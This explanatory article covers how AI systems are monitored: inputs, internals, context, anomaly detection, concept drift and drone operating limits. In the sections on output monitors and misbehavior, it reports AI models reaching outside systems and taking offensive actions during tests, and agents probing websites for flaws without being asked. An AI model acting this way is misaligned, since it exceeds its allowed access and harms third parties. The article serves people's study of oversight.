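# Monitoring context and monitoring inputs to detect AI misbehavior

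## What an AI monitor can watch

AI monitoring means collecting and analyzing records from a running AI system to find out whether it still behaves as its operators intend. Operators of ordinary software have long logged response times, error rates and outages, but these measurements miss many problems in systems that contain a machine-learning model. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) that such a system can stay online and return technically valid answers while the answers get worse.

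AI systems still need monitoring after release, even if they were tested beforehand. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. Most tests take place in controlled settings that leave out much of what people do with a system, and a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

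An operator who wants to catch misbehavior can monitor what the model takes in and computes, or the circumstances in which it runs. It is hard to establish how well either works in practice, despite the number of products on sale. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

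### The parts of a monitored system

Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to scan the office network and list every machine with an open port. A coding agent is a language model that writes programs and runs them through connected tools. A network scan sends connection requests to a range of addresses and records which machines answer. Administrators scan their own networks to take inventory and find weak spots, but intruders can run the same commands on other people's networks to choose a target.

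The *input* is the data the model processes. Here it is the text of the request and any files or instructions that come with it. For a driving system it would be a camera image, and for a fraud detector it would be the transaction's fields. The *internals* are the numerical activations the model computes while it reads its input and produces its output. The *output* is what the model produces, in this case a scanning command and later a written list of machines.

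The *context* is the set of facts about the deployment that people or systems record outside the model's input, and each fact is a context variable. Engineers also call the text in a model's prompt its "context", but here that text counts as input. For the scan, useful context variables include the type of account, the tools the agent can reach, the category of task, and whether the agent is running on the office network or in a sealed test environment. Much of this comes from *telemetry*, the records a deployed system keeps of its use, such as accounts, times, tool calls and error codes.

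A *monitor* is the component that turns one or more of these signals into an alarm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic design in which the monitor captures a model's inputs and predictions, calculates a metric from them and checks the metric for deviations from expected behavior. The later review by Naveed and colleagues divides the process into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. For the scanning agent, someone first decides that scans of outside addresses are unacceptable (define). The system then logs each command (observe), and a rule compares the addresses with the permitted range (detect). A security engineer gets a message (notify), works out what happened (analyze) and cuts off the agent's access (respond). Even a complete log of commands is of little use unless a rule or person decides which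 commands are bad.

### Four objects of monitoring

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, surveyed ways of gathering evidence that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its job. They list four things to monitor once the component is in use, each with a fairly modest example:

- **Inputs.** Engineers can check that values lie within acceptable bounds before the model receives them.
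- **Environment.** They can check that the observed surroundings match the assumptions they made while building the model.
- **Internals.** They can guard against faults such as a single event upset, in which an outside effect changes the state of a microelectronic device.
- **Outputs.** They can borrow an old arrangement from safety engineering and run a highly reliable monitor beside a less reliable component.

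The third example is dated. Ashmore and colleagues were thinking of corrupted hardware, whereas the internals monitors in Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues' *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) mostly compare a healthy network's activations with the patterns that its training data produced. A related tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that engineers train to read one property from a model's internals. A probe on the coding agent might estimate whether the model represents the request as an attack.

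Some surveys do not list the environment as a separate thing to monitor. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists inputs, outputs and internal state as things a monitor can observe, and relies on the inputs to check that operating conditions match training conditions. This works for a camera in fog, because the fog is visible in the image. It does not work for the network scan, because the words "scan the office network" do not establish who owns the network, however carefully they are read.

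This is why inputs and internals are grouped together, separately from context. A model computes its internals from its input, using what it learned in training, so activations can show how the model has interpreted a request but cannot supply a fact about the deployment that never reached the model. (A flipped bit in the hardware is an exception, because it leaves a trace in the internals but not in the input.) Internals do add information about the model itself. Ferreira and colleagues note that two networks trained on the same data can behave differently on new inputs, so a monitor that looks only at the input may struggle to predict where a particular network will fail. But internals still don't reveal who owns the office network, which is the sort of fact that context variables can carry. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) defines context as auxiliary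 information beyond a model's features, predictions and labels, and finds that most monitoring research neglects it.

A monitor can also watch a model's outputs, which are neither context nor inputs. Outputs are what cause harm, so an output monitor can judge an action directly instead of predicting it from the request or the context. However, it can only act after the model has decided on an action and before the action takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such monitor, which the company built after its models reached outside systems during tests. A classifier flags a model's attempts to aggressively probe or escape a test environment, then blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier also reacts when a model unexpectedly gets internet access, which is part of the context, so real monitors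 do not always fit into one category.

An output monitor also needs some way to identify bad outputs. Ashmore and colleagues suggest comparing outputs with "reasonable" values and, when an output fails this check, running the model again or substituting a fixed safe value or the last good one. They leave open how to make such a monitor strict enough to protect people but loose enough to keep the model useful. Blocking every scan, for example, would be easy but would stop the administrator from doing ordinary work.

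### Where context ends and input begins

Most of the difficult cases in the scanning example come down to where a fact is recorded.

| Record | Category |
|---|---|
| "I am the network administrator", typed into the request | Input |
| The account's verified type, in the provider's database | Context |
| The presence of a scanning tool among the agent's connections | Context |
| The fact that the agent called the tool, with the time and any error code | Context |
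| The command and addresses inside the call | Output |
| The list of open ports that the tool sends back | Input to the next step |

A user can type any job title into a prompt but cannot change a verified account type by rewording the request, because the provider assigns it after a check. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates the difference with a prompt that asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a web programming tool. From a default account, the system flags the chat as a possible security risk or the model declines and offers safer help. From an account that the company has vetted for defensive security work, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. A monitor that reads only the prompt could not produce both results, because the wording is the same.

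The same fact can appear in both context and input. If an operator pastes the account type into the model's instructions, the pasted copy is input and the database entry remains context, and the two may differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports an incident in which input and context differed. During security tests, Anthropic's model Claude received a description of a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The description was input, and the live connection was context. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. A monitor that trusted the description would have been wrong about Claude's environment, and so would a context monitor that checked the planned configuration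 but not the connection itself. Recording a fact outside the prompt makes it harder for a user to fake, but does not guarantee that it is true.

Tool call records need to be separated into the fact of each call and its content, because logging software tends to bundle the two. Naveed and colleagues count "execution traces", meaning an agent's step logs and records of its tool calls, as a single type of signal. But an operator can record that an agent called a scanner forty times in an hour with or without keeping the addresses it scanned. The count gives some information about how the agent is working, but the operator needs the addresses to tell whether any scan hit somebody else's network.

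### Three kinds of misbehavior

Misbehavior means an output or action that is wrong or unacceptable in the situation where it occurs. It can come from the model's mistakes, from the user, or from the model doing something nobody asked for.

A *model error* is a failure to do the task correctly. For example, an employee asks for a scan of 256 addresses, but the agent gets the range wrong and scans 65,536. Such errors can occur even when the request is ordinary and nobody means any harm. Ferreira and colleagues observe that even the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard test, was right only about 91% of the time on images from the same distribution as its training data.

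*Misuse* is a person's use of a working model for an unacceptable end, such as scanning a competitor's network. The agent may do exactly what the user wanted. On the help page for its vetted-access program, OpenAI classifies "dual-use" activities as cyber abuse when someone carries them out with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or beyond the authorization granted. The last two conditions concern permission, which the text of a command does not show.

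In *unwanted conduct by the model itself*, the user asks for something harmless and the model does something else while carrying out the request. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an example found by the research organization Transluce. During routine data-fetching tasks, the agents probed data providers' websites for flaws. A filter on the users' requests would have found little to flag, because the tasks were routine.

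Real cases can mix the three. In the Anthropic tests, people had set the models an attack exercise and connected the environment by mistake, which suggests human error, but Anthropic's assessment also calls the models' actions misaligned, although narrow in scope. When its researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

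### Scoring a monitor

Evaluations of monitors commonly use three measures. *Recall* is the share of real failures that a monitor flags. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are real failures. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The last two are easy to confuse, but they have different denominators. If the monitor watches for unauthorized scans, the engineer on duty can use precision to estimate how many alarms will be worth investigating, while an honest administrator can use the false alarm rate to estimate how often a legitimate scan will be stopped. Precision also depends on how common unauthorized scans are, so the same monitor may have high precision at one company and low precision at another.

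All three measures depend on what the evaluator counts as a failure. Many monitors look for *out-of-distribution* inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, and designers often score these monitors on how many such inputs they find. Ferreira and colleagues would instead score monitors on the model's wrong predictions they catch, arguing that some unusual inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are unsafe. Their test is better for anyone worried about misbehavior, because a monitor could flag every oddly worded request to the coding agent and still miss the plainly worded one that led the agent to scan the wrong range.

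### Limits and baselines

A monitor can use context in two ways. The first is as a *limit monitor*, which raises an alarm when a context variable leaves its permitted range, for example when the test environment has acquired an internet connection or an unverified account has a scanning tool attached. In engineering, the permitted ranges often come from an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which an automated system or component is designed to work. Others are set ad hoc, as in Leest and colleagues' example of a rule that raises an alert if the fraction of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. None of these rules checks what the model did, so a limit monitor can raise an alarm before anything has gone wrong and will miss any misbehavior that happens inside the permitted range.

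A *baseline monitor* compares behavior with what is normal in the same context. Forty scans in an hour may be low for a security-testing firm, but even one is odd from an agent that the accounting department uses for spreadsheets. The context variable here, the type of customer, is not itself a violation and only determines the standard by which the monitor judges the scans. Naveed and colleagues note more generally that the same metric can lead to different conclusions under different baselines and thresholds.

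The weakest part of such monitors is the baseline, which usually comes from a record of past use. A new customer has no record, and an existing customer may have been scanning other people's networks without authorization from the first day, in which case the monitor treats those scans as normal.

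## What inputs and context can each reveal

A language model's output depends on its input and on chance, because the software that runs the model usually draws each word at random from probabilities the model computes. Whether the output counts as misbehavior can also depend on other facts, such as who owns the network a coding agent scans. If an administrator and an intruder send the agent identically worded requests, a monitor that reads only the text can't tell them apart.

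How much this matters depends on how often such pairs turn up, and information theory offers a way to measure it.

### Splitting the information

Let X be the input, Y the output and C the context of a request, and let F be 1 if the result is misbehavior and 0 if it is not. F is a function of X, Y and C. *Mutual information*, written I(F; X), is the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about F, in bits. It is zero if inputs are no guide to failure, and it can't exceed H(F), the uncertainty about F before anyone looks at the request. For input and context together, the chain rule of information theory gives:

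I(F; X, C) = I(F; X) + I(F; C | X)

The left side is all the information that the input and context of a request give about failure. I(F; X) is the part available from the input alone. I(F; C | X) is what the context adds once the input is known, so it is the most information an operator can gain by adding context to an input monitor. It is zero if the operator pastes every relevant fact into the prompt, and large if failures depend mostly on who owns a network and the requests rarely mention the owner.

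The boundary between the two terms can move. If security testers tend to write in a recognizable style, the text hints at the type of account, and this hint counts toward I(F; X) until other users copy the style. An agent can also look up who owns an address before scanning it, and the answer becomes input to the next step, where an input monitor can read it.

Some uncertainty, written H(F | X, C), remains even when a monitor has both the inputs and the context. The same request from the same account may lead the agent to scan the right range on one run and a much larger range on the next. Nobody can tell which range the agent will scan until it has written the command.

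### What internals add

While a model reads a prompt, it computes its activations from the prompt with fixed weights, so the activations are a function of the input, t(X). A theorem called the *data processing inequality* then applies:

I(F; t(X)) ≤ I(F; X)

Anyone with the prompt and a copy of the model can compute the activations, so the activations can't contain any information about F that isn't in the prompt. They may contain less, because a model can discard details as it computes.

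This seems to make it pointless to monitor internals, but the theorem assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the standard definition, the messages hold a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, since a powerful enough computer could decrypt them. To anyone without such a computer they are noise. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

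I_V(X → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | X)

Here H_V(F | X) is the lowest average prediction loss any member of V can achieve with X, and H_V(F) is the lowest without X. If V contains only simple classifiers, t(X) can hold far more usable information than X, just as a decrypted message holds more than the encrypted one.

Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that a computed feature makes existing information more usable but adds none. The second description is safer for monitoring. A probe may be able to detect from a model's activations that a request resembles an attack, even if it couldn't detect this from the raw text. It still can't determine who owns the network if the prompt gave no clue.

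The limit can rise a little once the model starts to write. Each sampled word goes back into the model, so later activations depend on the output so far as well as on the prompt. They can hold at most I(F; X, Y), which may be more than I(F; X). The agent that sometimes scans too large a range gets the same prompt on every run, so nothing computed from the prompt alone can identify the bad runs, but activations from after the agent has written the wrong range can reflect the mistake. A monitor that reads the finished command has access to the same mistake, though perhaps in a less convenient form. Neither this monitor nor one that reads activations has the context, so both lack I(F; C | X, Y).

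### A worked example

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests in a day, 1,000 from authorized security testers and 9,000 from other accounts. Each group sends 100 requests for a network scan, and all 200 use the same wording. Of the 100 scan requests from the other accounts, 50 are illegitimate. The 9,800 requests that don't ask for a scan are harmless.

The provider could flag requests by their content, by the account they come from, or by both:

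| Rule | Requests flagged | Illegitimate scans caught | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every scan | 200 | 50 | 25% | 1.5% |
| Flag every request from an unauthorized account | 9,000 | 50 | 0.56% | 90% |
| Flag scans from unauthorized accounts | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.5% |

All three rules have a recall of 100%, so they differ only in how many harmless requests they stop. Combining the account rule with the scan rule doubles the scan rule's precision, even though the account rule seems useless by itself.

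The formula explains why. In this example, H(F) is 0.0454 bits per request, which is small because failures are rare. Knowing whether a request is for a scan removes 0.0292 bits, or 64% of the uncertainty. The type of account then removes another 0.0062 bits, or 14%. For someone who has not read the request, the type of account removes only 0.0008 bits. Account type therefore removes about eight times as much uncertainty when combined with the input as it does alone, and an evaluator who tested it alone would probably discard it. The remaining 22% of the uncertainty comes from the 100 scans by unauthorized accounts. Half of these are legitimate, and neither variable can distinguish them from the other half.

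If five of the testers' 100 scans come from a hijacked account, the day has 55 illegitimate scans. The combined rule still flags the same 100 requests with 50% precision, but it misses all five scans from the hijacked account, so its recall falls to 91%. The cruder rule that flags every scan catches all 55, and its precision rises slightly to 27.5%.

An engineer who investigates only the flagged requests would see no sign that anything had changed. An intruder who can't pass as a vetted user just by claiming to be one can still steal a vetted account, and exempting such accounts gives intruders more reason to steal them. To catch the five scans, the provider needs to check something that differs between the tester and the intruder, such as the device used to log in or the addresses in the command.

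### Judging behavior by its context

The combined rule is a hand-written version of an older idea from data mining. *Conditional Anomaly Detection* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2007) separates out the columns of a data table that a user would never take as a direct sign of trouble, but which affect what to expect in the other columns. It calls these "environmental attributes". A *contextual anomaly*, or conditional anomaly, is a record whose behavior is unusual among records with a similar context. *Wisdom of the Contexts* (Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of household heating, where high energy use is normal in winter but suspicious in summer, although a warm day is not itself a fault. Song and colleagues were motivated by the fact that people stop using detection software if it reports too many unremarkable records.

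An ordinary anomaly detector scores a behavior b by its overall probability, p(b), while a contextual detector scores it by p(b | c), its probability in context c. Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Context*, explain what goes wrong when designers leave out the context. The overall probability is an average over contexts:

p(b) = Σ p(b | c) p(c)

A behavior that is very rare in its own context can still have a high p(b), its average probability across contexts, because it is common in another context. For example, a camera may show a person in a museum gallery. At night, a guard on patrol is normal but a stranger is not. During opening hours, a visitor can kneel without raising concern, but a staff member who kneels looks suspicious. A more powerful model of p(b) would not fix this, because many different sets of contextual probabilities produce the same average. Scoring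 the behavior in every context and taking the best or worst score doesn't help either, because the best score can hide real anomalies and the worst can make ordinary behavior look alarming.

The simplest contextual score is the Z-score, which Bindini, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection*, trace to medical statistics:

Z = (b − f(c)) / S

Here f(c) is the behavior a model predicts from the context, and S is the standard deviation of the prediction errors. Analysts typically flag a score above 2. Suppose agents at security-testing firms average 60 scans an hour, with a standard deviation of 15, and agents in ordinary IT departments average 10, with a standard deviation of 5. An agent that runs 40 scans in an hour would score −1.3 at a testing firm and 6 in an IT department.

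These scores use a separate S for each kind of customer. If both kinds shared a pooled S (about 11, if the groups are the same size), an IT department that ran 30 scans would score only 1.8 and go unflagged, although it is four of its own standard deviations above its average. A testing firm that ran 85 would score 2.2 and be flagged for fairly ordinary behavior. *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* (2025) similarly points out that detectors that ignore context and apply a single threshold make sense only if all contexts are alike. Bindini and colleagues address this by fitting one model for the expected behavior and another for its spread.

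An agent's scan count, working hours and address ranges might each look normal for its customer even when the combination does not. *Flow-CAD* (2026), a method for such cases, learns how several columns of behavior vary together in a given context. It then divides each record's score among the columns so that an analyst knows which values to inspect first.

Someone still has to decide which columns are context, and the right choice can depend on the fault. In the heating example, weather is the context for judging how much heat a house consumes. But a broken valve sends too much hot water through the pipes for the amount of heat consumed, so heat consumption is the context for detecting it. Calikus and colleagues tested combinations of contexts on 18 datasets and concluded that no single context reveals every kind of anomaly. Similarly, an agent's scan count is the behavior when someone asks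 whether an accounting department should be scanning at all, but it is the context when an engineer wants to know why the agent sends so much network traffic.

### When the context itself is unusual

Calikus and colleagues say that an object that deviates only in its context "should be ignored". A limit monitor instead raises an alarm based on the context alone.

A monitor should ignore an unusual context when the context is harmless and the system still works there. Bindini and colleagues' main application is measuring the aorta, whose normal width depends on a patient's age, sex, height and weight. A cardiologist wants to know whether the aorta is too wide for this patient, so an alarm that goes off because the patient is overweight would be a nuisance. A limit alarm is right when the context is itself the hazard, as when a sealed test environment turns out to have an internet connection,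 or when nobody has tested the system in those conditions. The second reason is why vehicles have operational design domains. A rough test is whether an engineer who learned only the context would act on it.

Benchmarks for contextual detectors can't settle the choice between monitoring context and monitoring inputs, because of how researchers make the anomalies. For their tests on five public datasets, Bindini and colleagues rescaled the behavior column to run from 0 to 1, picked some records at random, and moved the behavior in each by between 0.1 and 0.5, leaving the context columns unchanged. Their method beat its competitors, but the test contained no dangerous contexts, so a detector couldn't lose points for ignoring them.

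A new context is harder, because a baseline monitor has no earlier behavior to compare with. Liang and Parthasarathy (2016), in *Robust Contextual Outlier Detection*, illustrate this with a toy example in which a cardholder's income is the context and transaction size is the behavior. A few cardholders have incomes so far from everyone else's that they have no real peers. When Liang and Parthasarathy ran Song and colleagues' method on this data, it gave the highest outlier score to one of these cardholders, whose spending fitted the general trend, and very low scores to three others whose spending did not.

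Their remedy is to borrow from other contexts when peers are scarce:

expected behavior = λ × (average among peers) + (1 − λ) × (prediction from everyone)

The weight λ is the square root of a cardholder's number of peers, divided by the largest such square root in the data. A cardholder with no peers gets a λ of zero, so the method relies entirely on the trend across all cardholders. Shulman (2019), in *Unsupervised Contextual Anomaly Detection using Joint Deep Variational Generative Models*, also draws on other contexts, by compressing each context into a simpler representation in which a new one may resemble a familiar one.

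Bindini and colleagues' method can decline to judge a case when its score is too uncertain. It puts a 95% interval around each score, and the interval widens where the data have few similar contexts. They demonstrate this on simulated heights of girls, most of them young, and mark cases with an interval wider than 2 as ones where the method can abstain.

The right approach for an AI agent depends on how new its context is. For a new customer in a familiar industry, borrowing from similar customers seems reasonable. For an agent with a tool that no agent has had before, there is no trend to extend, so a confident score would have no basis. Abstaining is better, provided the case then goes to a person or a limit monitor. If the software treats "cannot judge" as "normal", misbehavior in new contexts will go unnoticed.

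### When the right answer changes

Context can also change while the requests stay the same. Suppose a company sells a branch office, including its network, over a weekend. An employee's request to scan that network would be legitimate on Friday, but an identical request on Monday would target machines that belong to another company.

This is an example of *concept drift*, in which the right answer for the same input changes. Researchers define the term differently. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use it for any change over time in the distribution that produces the data. They distinguish *real drift*, a change in the right answers given the inputs, from *virtual drift*, a change in the inputs themselves. Others reserve "concept drift" for real drift and call virtual drift "data drift". *Time to Retrain?* (2024) attributes much confusion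 to the loose vocabulary, and notes that many methods advertised as detecting concept drift can't detect it unless the inputs change too.

Real drift fits the formula from the start of this section. When real drift has occurred, and only then, the date tells someone who already knows the input more about the right answer, just as the type of account did for network scans. Time then acts as a context variable, usually as a stand-in for some other fact that changed, such as the owner of the branch office. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) attributes such drift to changes in a "hidden context".

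Unlabeled inputs alone can't reveal real drift. If the requests have the same distribution before and after the sale, so does any quantity that a monitor computes from them, including the model's confidence and its activations. An alarm based on such a quantity will go off as often after the sale as before.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves a version of this result and tests it on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs degraded with noise, blur and similar effects. The monitor pooled estimates of the model's error over 10,000 images. AUROC is the probability that a monitor ranks a bad case above a good one, so 0.5 is chance. The monitor's AUROC was 0.955 when the images changed and exactly 0.500 when only their correct labels changed.

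Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, found the same pattern in records of 1.37 million loans. Four monitors tracked the applicants' features and the model's scores, confidence and uncertainty. They reacted to altered features, but when Solozobov altered only the outcomes, the four readings did not change at all. This was inevitable because the monitors received the same numbers with or without the altered outcomes, and Solozobov calls the result a "structural verification". Operators would most like to know how often real drift leaves the inputs untouched, but neither experiment measures this.

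When drift changes the inputs, monitors have some evidence of it. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) classes mixed drift, in which both the inputs and the right answers change, as detectable. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes tracking changes in the right answers indirectly, by considering the classifier as well as the raw inputs. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, if change is gradual, a monitor may be able to follow two classes as they move, even if the inputs end up with the same overall distribution they started with. None of this would help with the branch office, where the sale happened all at once and the requests did not change.

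The direct solution is to collect true labels, meaning the right answers, but they tend to come late. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) note in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* that most published detectors need true labels immediately. Solozobov puts the usual wait in fraud detection at 30 to 180 days. Late labels can still be useful. For a model that ranks stocks, Sanderink found that an index built from realized results separated good trading days from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with about 0.55 for pooled scores that used no results.

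Context can give a faster warning. If the company updates its register of networks on the day of the sale, a monitor that checks addresses against the register will catch Monday's scan before the buyer complains. If nobody updates the register, this monitor will miss the scan too.

### Do models fail because of their inputs?

Leest and colleagues reviewed 94 studies from data mining, databases, software engineering and machine learning in the largest survey of context in this field. They sorted the ways these studies use context into 20 recurring patterns and matched each pattern to the monitoring tasks it supports.

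Their main example is a website with a model that predicts which customers are about to leave. One of the model's inputs is the number of page visits, and an alarm goes off because visits from younger users have suddenly dropped. The site's own marketing campaign may have temporarily brought in more older shoppers, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed the data format without telling anyone, in which case the engineer needs to repair the pipeline. The input shows that something has changed, but the alarm looks the same in all three cases. To find the cause, the engineer has to check the context, which here means the marketing calendar, error logs, the age of the stored data and market news.

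Leest and colleagues wrote in one version of their abstract that models in production "do not fail due to statistical anomalies in their input data" but because their environment no longer matches the assumptions made in training. They softened "not" to "not merely" in a later version.

The bold version is wrong about what a monitor can detect. In Leest and colleagues' own example, a change of format corrupts the page-visit numbers, and this anomaly in the input data may cause the model to fail. Sanderink's degraded photographs are another counterexample. Leest and colleagues may have meant the claim to be about ultimate causes, so that the change of format is the real problem and the corrupted numbers are a symptom. But that reading doesn't help an engineer decide what to measure, and the symptom may be easier to measure than the cause.

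The weaker version is true, but it requires only that inputs don't reveal some failures, and the branch office example shows that such failures can exist. It would help an operator to know what proportion of failures are of this kind, but a review that classifies how researchers use context can't provide that figure.

The evidence on false alarms is better. Leest and colleagues report that standard statistical tests for drift often overwhelm engineers with alerts, and that domain knowledge helps separate ordinary fluctuations from real failures. Solozobov cites an extreme case from deployed supply-chain models, in which every test for a change in the data was highly significant but none of the changes mattered to the business.

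## Monitoring operating conditions in vehicles and aircraft

Engineers who build automated vehicles and aircraft use context mainly to limit the conditions in which a system may operate. They define these limits in an operational design domain (ODD). The idea comes from the car industry, and aviation regulators later adopted it for machine learning.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions in which a machine-learning component is "specifically designed to function as intended". These conditions can include weather, place and time of day. The definition covers each parameter's distribution as well as its range, and the limit on one parameter can depend on the value of another, so an aircraft might have to fly more slowly at higher altitudes. EASA uses a separate term, *operational domain*, for the conditions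 in which the whole system has to work. The two often differ. For example, a drone can fly at a height from which its software can't recognize a person.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, apply both terms to a drone that stands in for an air taxi. A neural network checks images from the drone's downward-facing camera for people on the landing site, since the aircraft must not land if anyone is there. The team, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), set these limits:

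| Condition | Whole aircraft | Person detector | What the detector's limit protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | The size of a person in the image |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Sharpness |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | The view of a person from above |
| Area | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | A plain, consistent background |

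### From a written limit to an alarm

Software can't check an altitude limit of 20 to 50 meters until someone has specified what to measure and how. Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe the steps for the same drone in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. An engineer enters the limits in a model of the aircraft and its surroundings. The model exports a text file with a lower and upper bound for each parameter, plus optional warning bounds, which for altitude are 25 and 45 meters. A script then turns every bound into a trigger in RTLola, a language for checking streams of sensor data.

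The engineer must still match each parameter to a column in the flight log by hand, and the units may not agree. The drone logged its altitude in millimeters above sea level, while the limit refers to height above the ground. The finished monitor uses altitude triggers of 200 and 230 meters, the original limits plus an offset of 180. During flight, the drone instead looks up the terrain height on an elevation map and subtracts it from its GPS altitude. A mistake in the offset or the map would shift the limit without triggering an alarm.

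Some conditions are easy to specify but hard to measure. An ODD can exclude cobblestones, for example, but a sensor may struggle to distinguish them from concrete. Engineers can define some of these terms through measurements, such as light rain as small droplets falling below a certain rate. If no sensor can establish a condition, or the sensor fails, Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the component is not safe to use. This is stricter than assuming conditions are normal when they can't be judged, but each condition engineers add creates another way for the component to become unusable.

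Torens, Schirmer and Durak, in *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, give the check a formal definition. An ODD O is a set of constraints, each of which is true or false in the system's current state s, and the state satisfies the ODD only if all of them are true:

s ⊨ O ⟺ c(s) = true for every c in O

Suppose a laser altimeter works only below 15 meters and 10 meters per second. Its ODD holds at 14 meters and 8 meters per second but not at 15 meters and 9 meters per second, although little has changed. The warning bounds are meant to give a pilot some notice before the altimeter leaves its ODD.

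### What happens at the boundary

In the DLR design, a safety switch accepts the person detector's output only while every limit holds and the image passes a separate check. Otherwise, a warning light comes on, and a counter displays how many images from the last 30 seconds fell outside the ODD. The pilot can still see the camera image and abort the landing. In a finished air taxi, the system would also switch off automated landing and hand control to the pilot. The DLR team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so its flights did not test the handover.

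Designers also have to decide whether a component may restart once conditions return to normal. If it has to stay off, a single gust that tilts the camera could disable person detection for the rest of the flight. Allowing restarts avoids this, but the detector could then switch on and off repeatedly when the aircraft flies close to a limit.

Another option is to switch to a different component. Torens, Schirmer and Durak consider an aircraft with a laser altimeter that works up to 30 meters and a GPS altimeter that works from 15 to 1,000 meters. Their algorithm lists every state the aircraft could reach in the next step and activates enough components to cover all of them. Both altimeters work between 15 and 30 meters, so the aircraft can switch from one to the other in that range. If no component covers the next state, the aircraft needs an emergency procedure.

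### Learning the limits instead

A hand-written operational design domain (ODD) contains only the conditions somebody thought of. Torfah and Seshia proposed learning the monitor from examples instead, in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (2022). They tried this on an autonomous driving problem. They define the ODD as the conditions in which using the machine-learning component does not endanger the system. Their monitor reads a sequence of observations and predicts whether the system is about to leave those conditions.

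They train the monitor by *counterexample-guided refinement*. In general, this means fitting a first monitor, searching for cases it gets wrong, adding them to the training data and fitting it again. The search usually takes place in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

A learned monitor could detect that a speed is safe at noon but not at dusk, which separate limits on speed and time of day can't express. But it can only learn from conditions that the simulator can produce and the monitor can observe. It may also be harder to certify, because an inspector can read and question a written limit like "20 to 50 meters" but may have trouble reading and questioning a learned boundary. The later DLR work on switching components keeps the written limits.

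### The German flight tests

Torens, Jünger and colleagues tested their limits for the detector in October 2022 at an airfield near Cochstedt. They flew a six-rotor drone along the same route twelve times, over two landing sites and a cluster of containers that represented buildings. Mannequins represented people. The team deliberately broke the detector's limits on six flights: one was too high (80 meters), one was too low (10 meters), one was too fast, one was both too low and too fast, and two had the camera tilted at 45 degrees.

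The camera recorded 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random and labeled the 684 figures in them by hand. Precision and recall here describe the detector, not the monitor. Precision is the share of the detector's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of the labeled figures that it found.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the limits on altitude, speed and camera angle | 0.96 | 0.87 |

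This large improvement supports the idea that a few simple facts about a flight can identify conditions in which a detector works badly. But the size of the improvement depends on the mix of flights, and half of these flights were outside the limits, some of them far outside. If an air taxi broke its limits on one flight in a hundred, the monitor would barely change the average scores, although it might still matter a great deal on that one flight.

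The test also doesn't establish that the limits are in the right places. The DLR team based them on the available training data and engineering judgment, and reported only the combined effect of all three. Detection might be just as good at 60 meters as at 50, or the speed limit might contribute nothing. Some of the recorded flights differ in only one respect, such as an altitude of 40 or 80 meters, so comparing them could help to answer this. With about 49 labeled images per flight, though, the answers would be rough.

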